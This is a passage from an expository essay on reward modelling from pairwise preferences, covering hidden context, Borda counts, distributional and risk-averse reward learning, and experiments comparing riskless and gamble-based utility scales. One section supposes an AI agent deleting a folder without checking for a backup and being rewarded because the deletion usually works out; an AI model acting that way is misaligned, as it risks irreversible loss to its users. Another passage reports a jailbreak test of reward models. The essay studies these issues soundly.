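Suppose a tenant with broken heating asks what to do and doesn't mention where they live. A cautious reply recommends a formal complaint, which is worth 1 to the tenant wherever they live. A bold reply recommends withholding the rent, which is legal for 60% of the tenants who ask and worth 2 to them. The other 40% get evicted, which is worth −10. If these numbers are the tenant's vNM utilities, the bold reply is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8 on average.

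If annotators know the odds but not the tenant's location, and they maximize the tenant's expected utility, they prefer the cautious reply. The reward model then learns to rank the replies correctly.

Suppose instead that each annotator knows where the tenant lives, perhaps because they imagine the tenant in their own town. Then 60% of them choose the bold reply. If the developer pools the labels without recording the towns, the bold reply's Bradley–Terry score is higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Every annotator was right about their own town, but a policy trained on these scores would favour advice that leaves tenants 3.8 worse off on average.

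The labels give no information about the −10. If the wrong advice were only a nuisance, worth −0.1, the bold reply would average 1.16 and be the better one, but the annotators would make the same choices.

Some noise in the choices would help a little. If the annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula with these utilities as scores, the bold reply would win 44% of comparisons and score 0.25 lower. The scores would then rank the replies correctly, but they would barely reflect the size of the minority's loss, as in the example from Aouad and colleagues.

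### A ranking of gambles is still a ranking

When the annotators don't know the tenant's location, their attitude to risk affects which reply they choose. This still doesn't justify averaging the scores, because a policy that sometimes writes one reply and sometimes another creates another gamble that no annotator has judged.

A third reply might explain the law in each region. It is worth 2 to the 60% who can withhold rent and 1 to everybody else, or 1.6 on average. Suppose the uninformed annotators prefer it to the cautious reply 95% of the time, and prefer the cautious reply to the bold one 95% of the time. Both score gaps are then 2.94, so averaging the scores makes the cautious reply as good as a coin toss between the other two. But the coin toss has an expected utility of −0.6, compared with 1 for the cautious reply. The tenant should want at least an 86% chance of the third reply before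 accepting any risk of the bold one.

The scores rank the replies by expected utility, but an unknown function h can still stretch or compress the differences. The vNM axioms left the same function undetermined for choices between gambles.

Uncertain consequences could help a developer measure the scale, but only if the developer knew what annotators believed about those consequences, and preference datasets don't record such beliefs. If an annotator believed that some reply led to the same consequences as the bold reply half the time and as the third reply the other half, comparing it with the cautious reply would amount to the missing question about the coin toss. But the developer can't tell from the dataset whether the annotator believed this. An annotator who picks the cautious reply might dislike risk, or might overestimate how often tenants get evicted.

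The annotator might also miss the risk, for example when skimming a long piece of code. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that no method can use comparison frequencies alone to separate what annotators value from what they pay attention to and what they choose by default.

### Pooled labels and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the tenant's town, the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator was following. In the paper's model, annotators always choose the output with the higher utility in their context, so labels conflict only because contexts differ.

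They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an output beats the other candidates. The name comes from a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof for unlimited data and a separate score for each output. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that

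Borda(y) = E over candidates z of [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ].

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

The Borda count depends on which outputs the annotators compare. Suppose they also see a useless reply, worth 0 in every town. It is always worse than the cautious reply, but it is better than the bold reply in towns where withholding rent leads to eviction.

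| Reply | Beats cautious | Beats bold | Beats useless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Bold | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Useless | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the cautious reply now scores 0.31 higher than the bold one. Adding a reply that nobody should send has corrected the ranking by luck.

The fitted scores also depend on how often annotators see each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores fits the data exactly, the fitted model is the one closest to the observed choice frequencies in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If annotators compare the cautious and bold replies ten times as often as either other pair, the bold reply is again ahead by 0.31. None of this changes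 what happens to any tenant, so it can't change either reply's expected utility.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) criticizes the Borda count on different grounds, that it can fail to respect the majority. In its example, three of five people prefer blue to red to green, and the other two prefer red to green to blue. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the fitted model ranks red first even though a majority likes blue best. But if the five people represent five equally likely situations that one user might be in, the user should want whichever colour has the higher average utility, not necessarily the one that is best in most situations. The rankings don't determine which colour has the higher average, and in the tenant's case following the majority is a mistake.

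Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count averages an output's percentile among all the outputs in each context, rather than its utility. An eviction and a mild nuisance can therefore count the same if each is the worst result available in its context. Except for some unusual distributions, the scores do rank outputs by expected utility if the variation due to hidden context is independent across outputs and has the same distribution for each. The tenant's case violates this condition because the cautious reply is worth the same in every context, while the bold reply's value varies greatly. They prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, and they warn designers not to treat the learned scores as expected utilities.

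### Learning a distribution for each output

The remedy Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible utilities in place of a single score. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each output, assumes a normal distribution, and sets the probability that output a beats output b to

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ),

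where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A second, categorical version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values. Outputs with a wide distribution are the ones whose value seems to depend on something the reward model can't see.

Both versions were tested on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The data given to the reward model didn't indicate which instruction each label followed. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The risk-averse variants score each output by the 0.01-quantile of its distribution, the value its utility falls below 1% of the time.

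| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

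Without risk aversion, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model trained on the same labels. The improvement came from using the low quantile, which penalizes answers that one group of annotators likes and the other rejects. The experiment scored existing pairs of answers, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

In the tenant example, the method could show that the bold reply is riskier, because the cautious reply always beats the useless one and the bold reply beats the useless one only 60% of the time. But the labels are the same whether eviction is worth −10 or −0.1, so the estimate of how bad the bad outcomes are comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

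Ranking outputs by a low quantile isn't an expected-utility rule either. If we add the same 2% chance of disaster to an excellent output and a mediocre one, the 0.01-quantile is the disaster in both cases, so the rule ranks them equally, which violates the independence axiom.

### Recovering average utility

Researchers have since studied what extra assumptions or data would recover the average utility. Aouad and colleagues first explain why the usual fit does not recover it. They assume that a user's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features, and that feature differences between outputs are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the users' weights in which indecisive users count for more. A user's influence depends on the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first output. This product is 0.24 for a 60/40 choice and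 about 0.01 for a 99/1 choice, so a user who always splits 99/1 has about a twenty-fourth of the influence of one who always splits 60/40.

The proposed remedy, the Sign Estimator, finds the scores that agree with the most individual choices and ignores the size of the score gaps. If users' utilities vary symmetrically around the average, then when two outputs are compared, the one with the higher average utility wins more than half the time, so the scores that agree with the most choices put the outputs in the right order. If utilities are also weighted sums of features, and the comparisons cover enough combinations of features, this order determines the average weights up to a common multiplier. The estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

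Aouad and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person would be to prefer one response over the other. With about 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated weights and the true average fell from 63° under standard RLHF to 41° with the Sign Estimator (0° would be perfect). The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. A method that divided users into two groups and fitted a model to each beat standard RLHF but not the Sign Estimator.

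This improves pooling, but the "true" utilities in the experiment were calculated from the simulated people's choice probabilities with the logistic formula, so the experiment assumes that each person's log-odds are the right thing to average. Symmetry also matters, and the tenants' values are not symmetric. The bold reply's value is 4.8 above its average for 60% of tenants and 7.2 below it for the rest, so the Sign Estimator would select the reply that the 60% prefer, which is to withhold the rent.

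Without symmetry or a similar condition, the average can be impossible to recover. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far a policy's average utility can fall short of the best achievable, and find that for standard RLHF the worst case is unbounded when the comparison pairs aren't drawn independently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that developers can't identify the mix of annotator types from pairwise choices and would need rankings of at least three responses.

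Developers could also ask the same person the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula on each task, with their own bounded utilities as scores and a known level of noise. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility that the developer needs to detect. A simple method that estimates the utility differences for each user and task and averages them can need on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions, because capping the estimates at the largest possible difference biases them. Better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions, and no method can improve on that order. With these methods, halving Δ adds a fixed number of repetitions, whereas it can quadruple the number that the simple method needs.

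One of the better methods estimates the log-odds from W wins in d comparisons as H_W − H_{d−W}, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. With 3 wins out of 4 this gives 0.83, and with 4 out of 4 it gives 2.08, where the ordinary log-odds would be infinite. The average of this estimate approaches the true log-odds exponentially fast as d grows.

Asking people the same question repeatedly is hard to arrange. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early dataset from the chatbot comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. People may also remember their first answer, while the method treats repeated answers as independent. Repetition also works only if the variation in people's answers reflects their utilities. Annotators who know the tenant's town and always give the same answer would reveal nothing more if asked again.

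### Lucky trajectories

When an AI agent acts in an unpredictable environment, annotators often see the outcome. Suppose an agent needs to free up disk space and deletes a folder without checking for a backup. In 60% of cases nobody needed the folder, and the job finishes quickly. An annotator who judges the result will prefer these runs to ones in which the agent stopped to check. If the reward model scores only the agent's action, luck is a hidden context, and the pooled labels favour deletion just as they favoured withholding the rent. If the reward model also scores the result, lucky and unlucky runs get separate scores. Whether deletion is worth the risk then depends on the spacing between those scores, which was also the source of the earlier problem with averaging.

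Knox and colleagues compare judging by results to approving of a lottery ticket because it won. They measure a decision by its regret, the expected reward of the best available action minus that of the action taken, summed over the steps of a run. The best available action has zero regret even if it ends badly. In their example of the machine with a safe and a risky action, if the prize is worth 11, the winning and losing runs both have zero regret and the safe run has a regret of 0.5. An annotator who judges by regret is therefore indifferent between the win and the loss. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in a delivery game better than total reward did. But moves in the game had no random results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can disregard luck when judging decisions.

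Unfinished runs raise a different problem, because annotators have to imagine what comes next. A chess player might prefer a sequence of moves that captures the queen, even though they only care about winning. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models the annotator as summing the rewards so far and an estimate V of the rewards to come. Fitting both parts separates what the person wants from what they expect, even if their expectations are wrong.

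Their theorem comes close to justifying averaging. It assumes that the person ranks gambles over endless runs by expected total reward, and compares unfinished runs by comparing the gambles that would follow under some imagined future. Any rewards r that fit the comparisons of unfinished runs, together with a suitable V, then also rank the gambles correctly. As with the fragments that Skalse and colleagues studied, the scale comes from adding rewards over time, which isn't possible for a letter with a single score. The assumption about expected total reward carries this scale over to gambles.

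### Uncertainty about the score itself

Even if everyone agreed and every consequence were certain, the developer would still have to estimate the scores from limited data. Suppose one reply has won 3 out of 3 comparisons against an average reply, and another has won 300 out of 400. The best-fitting score is infinite for the first and 1.10 for the second. If we first treat every chance of winning as equally likely, the estimated chances become 80% and 75%, which still favours the first reply. But there is a 10% chance that the first reply's true chance of winning is below 56%, and a 10% chance that the second's is below about 72%.

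The usual objective uses only the estimated score, so it does not account for this difference. Liu and colleagues describe methods for computing confidence intervals for score differences, but a policy that maximizes the average estimate does not use them.

If the scores were vNM utilities, ignoring the spread would be fine, because expected utility would already account for uncertainty about how good an output is, as it does for any other gamble. Caution still makes sense because optimizing for estimated scores favors outputs whose scores are overestimated. If a thousand equally good replies have estimated scores with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 too high on average.

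*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a risk-averse method called UA-PbRL. The method gives each run a prior distribution for its chance of beating an average run, and this distribution is narrower when annotators have compared the run more often. It then learns a distribution of rewards and trains a policy to maximize the average over the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk). The paper compares UA-PbRL with standard preference-based training in three mazes and two robot simulations that contained risky regions. The table shows the standard method's result first and UA-PbRL's second.

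| Task | Average reward | Average reward in the worst 10% of runs | Average steps in risky regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 31 / 33 | −60 / −17 | 273 / 86 |
| Maze 2 | 63 / 65 | 42 / 53 | 121 / 5 |
| Maze 3 | 64 / 70 | 23 / 49 | 71 / 28 |
| Ant robot | −1,815 / −1,896 | −3,092 / −2,215 | 58 / 22 |
| Swimmer robot | −2,822 / −2,913 | −4,513 / −3,498 | 333 / 114 |

The robots earned slightly less reward on average but did much better in their worst runs. The risk-averse objective was essential to this result. When Xu and colleagues kept the reward distributions but maximized their average, the ant robot spent 53 steps in the risky region, nearly as many as with the standard method. The results come from only four training runs per method and vary widely, especially in the mazes.

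The experiment's design also helped the method. Xu and colleagues made some regions dangerous by adding random movement, which also made runs through those regions more varied, so each run was rarer in the comparisons. Scarce data was therefore a reliable sign of danger. A language model's rare outputs can be excellent as well as harmful, and a method that avoids outputs annotators have seldom seen would avoid both. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models on safety data and report fewer harmful responses to 280 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4o.

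Some methods use the word "risk" in a different sense. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a risk measure to DPO that applies to each token as the model writes. The measure is meant to control the risk that the trained model drifts too far from the reference model. A model can stay close to its reference and still give tenants advice that gets 40% of them evicted.

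## Experiments that compare the two scales

Experiments can help determine whether choices between sure things and choices between gambles reveal the same scale. The vNM axioms allow for Omar, Ruth and Ines, but most people might turn out to resemble Ruth. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured one scale without gambles and another from gambles, then checked whether the two agree up to a choice of unit and zero.

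### Strength of preference and gambles over money

Early studies looked for a relative risk attitude, meaning a nonlinear relation between riskless value and vNM utility. Krzysztofowicz and Koch studied the question in the 1980s, as did Pennings and Smidts in 2000. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, describe a problem with the classic studies. These studies assumed expected utility theory, so they had to attribute any mismatch between the scales to a relative risk attitude. But different ways of measuring utility from gambles gave different curves, although the theory requires them to agree. McCord and de Neufville reported in 1983 that these discrepancies were as large as those between risky and riskless scales. The relation a researcher found could therefore depend on which gambles they had used. Krzysztofowicz and Koch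 suggested that a theory other than expected utility might explain the mismatch better.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory is the best-known candidate. It values a gamble with a chance p of a larger prize x, and a smaller prize y otherwise, at

w(p)·U(x) + (1 − w(p))·U(y),

where w turns the stated chance into the weight it gets in the decision. Expected utility theory is the special case w(p) = p. In earlier experiments, people on average gave a chance of 1/3 a weight of about 1/3, but gave a chance of 2/3 a weight of only about 0.51.

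Abdellaoui and colleagues interviewed 50 economics students near Paris, one at a time, and dropped three who gave erratic answers. To build a scale from gambles, they asked each student to compare two. One paid 5,000 francs (about $830) with a chance of 1/3 and 2,000 francs otherwise. The other paid a larger sum t₁ with a chance of 1/3 and 1,000 francs otherwise. The experimenters adjusted t₁ until the student found the gambles equally good. Under prospect theory, this means

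w(1/3)·( U(t₁) − U(5,000) ) = (1 − w(1/3))·( U(2,000) − U(1,000) ).

The student then repeated the exercise with t₁ in place of the 5,000 francs, and so on up to t₆. The right-hand side never changes, so the sums 5,000, t₁, t₂, …, t₆ are equally spaced in utility, whatever w is.

For the riskless scale, the same students judged changes in sure amounts. They compared the change from 5,000 francs to t₁ with the change from t₁ to some larger sum, and said which mattered more to them. The experimenters adjusted the larger sum until the two changes seemed equally important to the student, then repeated the procedure with higher sums. The table shows the average sums at each step.

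| Step | From gambles (francs) | From strength of preference (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

On both scales the steps get wider, so an extra franc counts for less as the sums grow. The strength-of-preference sums are higher from the second step on, by 12% at the last step, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the students gave too much weight to the first interval, against which they judged all the others. This would raise the later sums without changing the curvature much. Still, answers varied widely among the 47 students, so a modest difference could exist without reaching significance.

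To check that the experiment could detect a mismatch, the researchers asked 34 of the students what sure sum they would value as much as a 2/3 chance of t₆ and a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs. Under expected utility theory, that sum has a utility of 2/3, so it should be close to t₄, or about 18,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. If a 2/3 chance has a weight of 0.51 instead, the prediction falls to about 14,500 francs, which does not differ significantly from the average answer. For a 1/3 chance of t₆, expected utility theory and probability weighting give the same prediction, and the students' answers fitted it.

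So the students' riskless scale matched the utility in prospect theory, but averaging it using the true probabilities would have mispredicted some of their choices between gambles. Suppose a student's strength of preference puts letter B 51% of the way from A to C. Averaging predicts that the student would be indifferent between B and a gamble with a 51% chance of C and A otherwise. But if the student gives a 2/3 chance a weight of only 0.51, they would need a 2/3 chance of C to give up B.

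Which of these numbers a developer should use depends on why people weight a 2/3 chance as 0.51. If the weighting is a mistake, like misreading the odds, then it is reasonable to average the riskless scale, and this experiment supports doing so well. If people would stand by the extra caution after reflection, the developer should respect it, but no set of vNM utilities can represent it, because prospect theory with such weights violates the independence axiom.

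Abdellaoui and colleagues used hypothetical sums because they couldn't afford to pay out thousands of francs, and smaller stakes would hardly have curved the utility function. They also took the probability weights from earlier studies instead of measuring each student's own. In their discussion, they report a more awkward result from another method, which adjusted the chance of winning instead of the prize. Its results partly disagreed with the others under expected utility theory, and disagreed more under prospect theory. They attribute this to a known upward bias in questions that people answer with probabilities, and they found these data noisier. But an indifference probability for a letter is also an answer of this kind, because a developer can't improve a letter by a set amount, as one can with a cash prize, and has to adjust the chance instead.

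The agreement also concerns judgments about which change matters more, whereas Bradley–Terry scores come from how often people choose one thing over another. It therefore doesn't answer Baccelli and Mongin's objection to treating choice frequency as strength of preference. Riskless scales obtained in other ways have matched the scale for gambles less well. Studies that infer one from choices between money now and more money later mostly find a difference, even after allowing for probability weighting, although delay introduces other considerations.

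### Health states

Health economists need such comparisons because the values they give to illnesses help decide which treatments a health service pays for. Their classic method is the standard gamble. A respondent chooses between living with an illness for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability p and death otherwise. The value of living with the illness is the respondent's indifference probability, the p at which they find the two options equally good, on a scale from death at 0 to full health at 1.

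In a 1999 study, Stalmeier and Bezembinder applied both approaches to migraine. In some questions, people chose between living 20 years with migraine on a fixed number of days a week and taking a gamble that could make it more or less frequent. In others, which involved no risk, they judged which of two differences was larger, such as the difference between zero days of migraine and one, or between one day and three. When the researchers allowed for probability weighting, the two scales agreed. The result resembles the one for money, except that migraines are something people want to avoid.

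Health economists also estimate values from choices between pairs of health states, often with the same logistic model that developers use for outputs. The fitted scale has no natural zero or unit, so to compare it with standard-gamble values they rescale it so that death is 0 and full health is 1. The log-odds still determine where the states in between fall, as with letter B.

A mismatch between the two values would not by itself show that the choice-based scale is wrong. A respondent who weights a 2/3 chance at 0.51 will report a standard-gamble value of about 0.67 for an illness whose utility is 0.51. Economists have used standard-gamble values to set priorities between old and young patients, and between preventing illness now and in the future. Those decisions are even further from the original question than a policy's choice between letters is. The usual defence of using the values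 this way is that no better data exist.

### Macaques choosing juice

The closest test of the Bradley–Terry case, from a laboratory at the University of Cambridge, used two male rhesus macaques as subjects and amounts of blackcurrant juice as outcomes. The monkeys used a joystick to choose between two options on a screen and received the juice after each choice. A horizontal line represented each possible amount, and a higher line meant more juice. The researchers collected several hundred choices a day, over 22 days with one monkey and 7 with the other.

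For the riskless scale, the monkeys chose between two sure amounts that differed by only 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06 ml, so they sometimes picked the smaller one. The researchers repeated this near each of nine amounts between 0.05 and 0.45 ml. At each amount, they used a logistic curve to estimate how often the monkey would pick the larger option when the difference was 0.03 ml. They converted each frequency to log-odds and added these up from the bottom of the range to the top, which effectively produces a Bradley–Terry scale.

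To build the scale from gambles, the experimenters found the sure amount that a monkey chose half the time over a coin toss between nothing and 0.5 ml. If nothing has a utility of 0 and 0.5 ml has a utility of 1, that amount has a utility of one half. They then used coin tosses between this amount and each end of the range to find the amounts with utilities of one quarter and three quarters, and divided the scale again in a further round.

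The scale from sure choices was close to a straight line, so each extra drop of juice added about the same score. The scale from gambles was S-shaped, steepening at small amounts and flattening at large ones. The monkeys took chances over most of the range and became cautious near the top, a bit like Omar with small drinks and Ines with large ones. If they had been risk-neutral in the sure-choice scores, they would have been roughly risk-neutral in amounts of juice as well.

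Prospect theory described the choices between gambles better than expected utility theory did, and it brought the two scales closer together, but they still differed significantly in both monkeys. A monkey's risky scale on a given day also did not predict its riskless scale on that day. The researchers then used each scale to predict how often the monkeys would pick the larger of two sure amounts. Predictions from the riskless scale had correlations of 0.44 and 0.48 with the actual frequencies, compared with only about 0.1 for predictions from the risky scale.

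The experiment used only two monkeys. Every gamble had 50–50 odds, so it measured the weight of only one probability. The riskless scale might also reflect how well the monkeys could tell the lines apart. The two lines were at nearly the same height, and a monkey that could distinguish lines equally well anywhere on the screen would produce a straight scale however it valued the juice. The same problem arises with the bicycles in Savage's example and with spelling mistakes in annotators' comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that choosing between sure amounts resembles a perceptual task, and that noise of a different form could have contributed to the mismatch.

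These doubts make it harder to say what the monkeys wanted, but they don't support averaging choice-based scores. A developer who fits a reward model also assumes constant logistic noise, and also can't tell whether a difference between outputs matters or is just easy to see.

The students' riskless scale agreed with their gambles after a correction for probability weighting, but the monkeys' scale did not. The cause could be a difference between species, or it could equally be the measurements, since the students judged how much changes mattered to them, while the monkeys' scale came only from how consistently they chose. An experiment that measured strength of preference, choice frequencies and gambles in the same people would separate these explanations, and would be more useful to developers than either study.

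### Language models as noisy choosers

Researchers can put the same questions to language models thousands of times, and for some models they can also observe the numbers that set the probability of each answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the usual way of sampling from a language model is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel noise. The language model gives every possible next token a number u, called a logit, and picks each token with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is the temperature. If it must answer with one of two labels, the log-odds of the first are therefore (u₁ − u₂)/τ.

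Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed that the form of the noise in human choices can't be inferred from the choices themselves. For a language model, the form of the sampling noise is known, but only within a single prompt. Across separate prompts, the logit for A over C need not equal the sum of the logits for A over B and B over C, so whether one score per option can describe all three still has to be tested. Knowing the form of the noise also doesn't imply that the logit for a gamble is the average of the logits for its outcomes.

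### The gamble test in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a scale fitted to models' choices has this averaging property. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, usually ten times in each order. Since 500 events make almost 125,000 pairs, they chose which to ask about as the experiment went on, favouring pairs whose scores were close so far and events that had appeared in few comparisons.

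They then fitted a Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses normal noise. It gives each outcome a mean utility and a variance, as the mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning does. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and in the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes.

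For the gamble test, Mazeika and colleagues added uncertain options to the comparisons. Some had stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For others, the model had to estimate the odds itself, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, which is a gamble over the possible candidates. The researchers fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. For both kinds of gamble, the average gap was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For gambles with unstated odds, the correlation between MMLU score and this gap was −67.6%.

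Including gambles is the right kind of test because it can distinguish people whom comparisons between certain outcomes cannot. Suppose a researcher adds a coin toss between letters A and C to the comparisons and fits Bradley–Terry scores to all of them. A scores 0 and C scores 4, so their average is 2.

| Person | Fitted score of the coin toss | Average of A and C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3.3 | 2 | 1.3 |
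| Ruth | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ines | 1.1 | 2 | 0.9 |

A small error on gambles like this one would be evidence that a model resembles Ruth and that averaging its scores predicts its choices between gambles.

An error that falls with capability is weaker evidence. The correlation describes a trend across models and is compatible with an error of any size in the best ones. Exam scores also explain less than half of the variation in error. Part of the error comes from inconsistent answers, which make every fitted utility less accurate. If all the models had resembled Omar, and the weaker ones had also answered erratically, the error would still have fallen with capability, but towards 1.3 instead of zero.

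Gambles between similar outcomes are a weak test, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. For a coin toss between letters with scores of 1 and 1.5, even Omar's error is only 0.03. A convincing test would report the errors on gambles with widely spaced outcomes separately. It would also check whether the fitted utilities are mostly above the average, as Omar's would be, or mostly below it, as Ines's would be, because an average of absolute errors doesn't show their direction.

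Money gambles with stated odds have a further problem, because a capable model can recognize an expected-value exercise and calculate the answer. Mazeika and colleagues see the gambles with unstated odds as evidence that models do more than plug in probabilities. That seems fair, but an error on these gambles can come from the utilities or from the probabilities used to average them. If more capable models make smaller errors, the reason might be that they have more coherent beliefs about elections.

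The Thurstone model also gives every option its own variance. A gamble between a wonderful and a terrible outcome can therefore differ from a sure outcome in variance as well as mean, but the test uses only the mean. If two options had equal means, each would still be chosen over the other half the time, but the one with the larger variance would win or lose less consistently against any third option. Bradley–Terry would have to represent both differences with a single score.

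### Risk attitudes and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in June 2026, all answering with a single token and without reasoning first. The models chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, both in per cent. The researchers assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − b·(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and b measures risk aversion (they write it β, which here already stands for the KL penalty). The quantity in brackets is the average squared return, so V is the expected value of x − b·x² for a return x, and therefore an expected utility. They also assumed that log-odds are proportional to differences in V, with a multiplier κ. Together these assumptions are the Fechner model over gambles, the case in which averaging is right.

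For the seven models whose logits were available, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in logit gaps. For people like Omar or Ines, the log-odds would not be proportional to differences in expected utility, so the good fit is modest evidence that these models resemble Ruth, at least for portfolios. But no option was a sure outcome, so there was no riskless scale to compare. The formula also can't be literally right as a utility of returns, because for Ministral 3, the most risk-averse model, it peaks at a return of about 44% and then falls, which would make a 60% return worse than a 44% one.

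All twelve models were risk-averse, and the most risk-averse model's b was nearly four times that of the least. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. According to the fitted formula, Qwen 3 (8B) would pick the riskier one 67% of the time and Ministral 3 (8B) 38% of the time.

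The models did well on several tests of consistency. They always gave the higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk, and they seldom contradicted themselves across three pairs. They did much worse when the researchers added a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to both. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the original two should have stayed the same. Buchanan and Foster measure this with an index equal to 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds. An index of 1 means no change. The table gives their results for six models, with each index converted back into a change in log-odds and then divided by κ to express it in percentage points of expected return. The conversions are rough because each index is an average over many comparisons.

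| Model | κ | Index | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in return (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 0.12 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

Gemma 4 has the worst index of the twelve and Llama 3.1 (8B) the best. But the useless third option moved Llama's valuation more than twice as far as Gemma's when measured in units of return. Llama's choices are so inconsistent that even a large change in value barely affects its log-odds. The index therefore partly measures how consistent a model's choices are.

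Either way, the shifts are large. A change of 2.7 in log-odds turns an even split into 94 to 6. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable while the intensity of its preferences is not. Averaging Bradley–Terry scores relies on the spacing between them, which depends on those intensities, so for these models the spacing is less reliable than the ranking.

### Different questions, different risk profiles

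A model's apparent attitude to risk also depends on its instructions. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question survey that financial planners use with clients. With neutral instructions, all six scored as average risk-takers. Telling the models to be aggressive or cautious changed the scores of the two trained to follow instructions much more than those of the other four. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 23 with neutral instructions, 45 when told to be aggressive, and 16 when told to be cautious.

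The same six models differed more when they chose between pairs of lotteries. Wang and colleagues fitted many families of utility function to these choices, with logistic noise, and tested them on new choices. The best function predicted 94% of new choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and between 60% and 75% for the other four models. Guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors are unavoidable, because a model whose choices are inconsistent can't be predicted perfectly. Wang and colleagues warn that a fitted utility function means little until someone has checked that it predicts the model's choices.

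For three of the six, including the 94% case, the best-fitting formula combined a lottery's outcomes without giving each outcome its own utility. These three therefore provide no risky scale to compare with a riskless one, even though the predictions are good.

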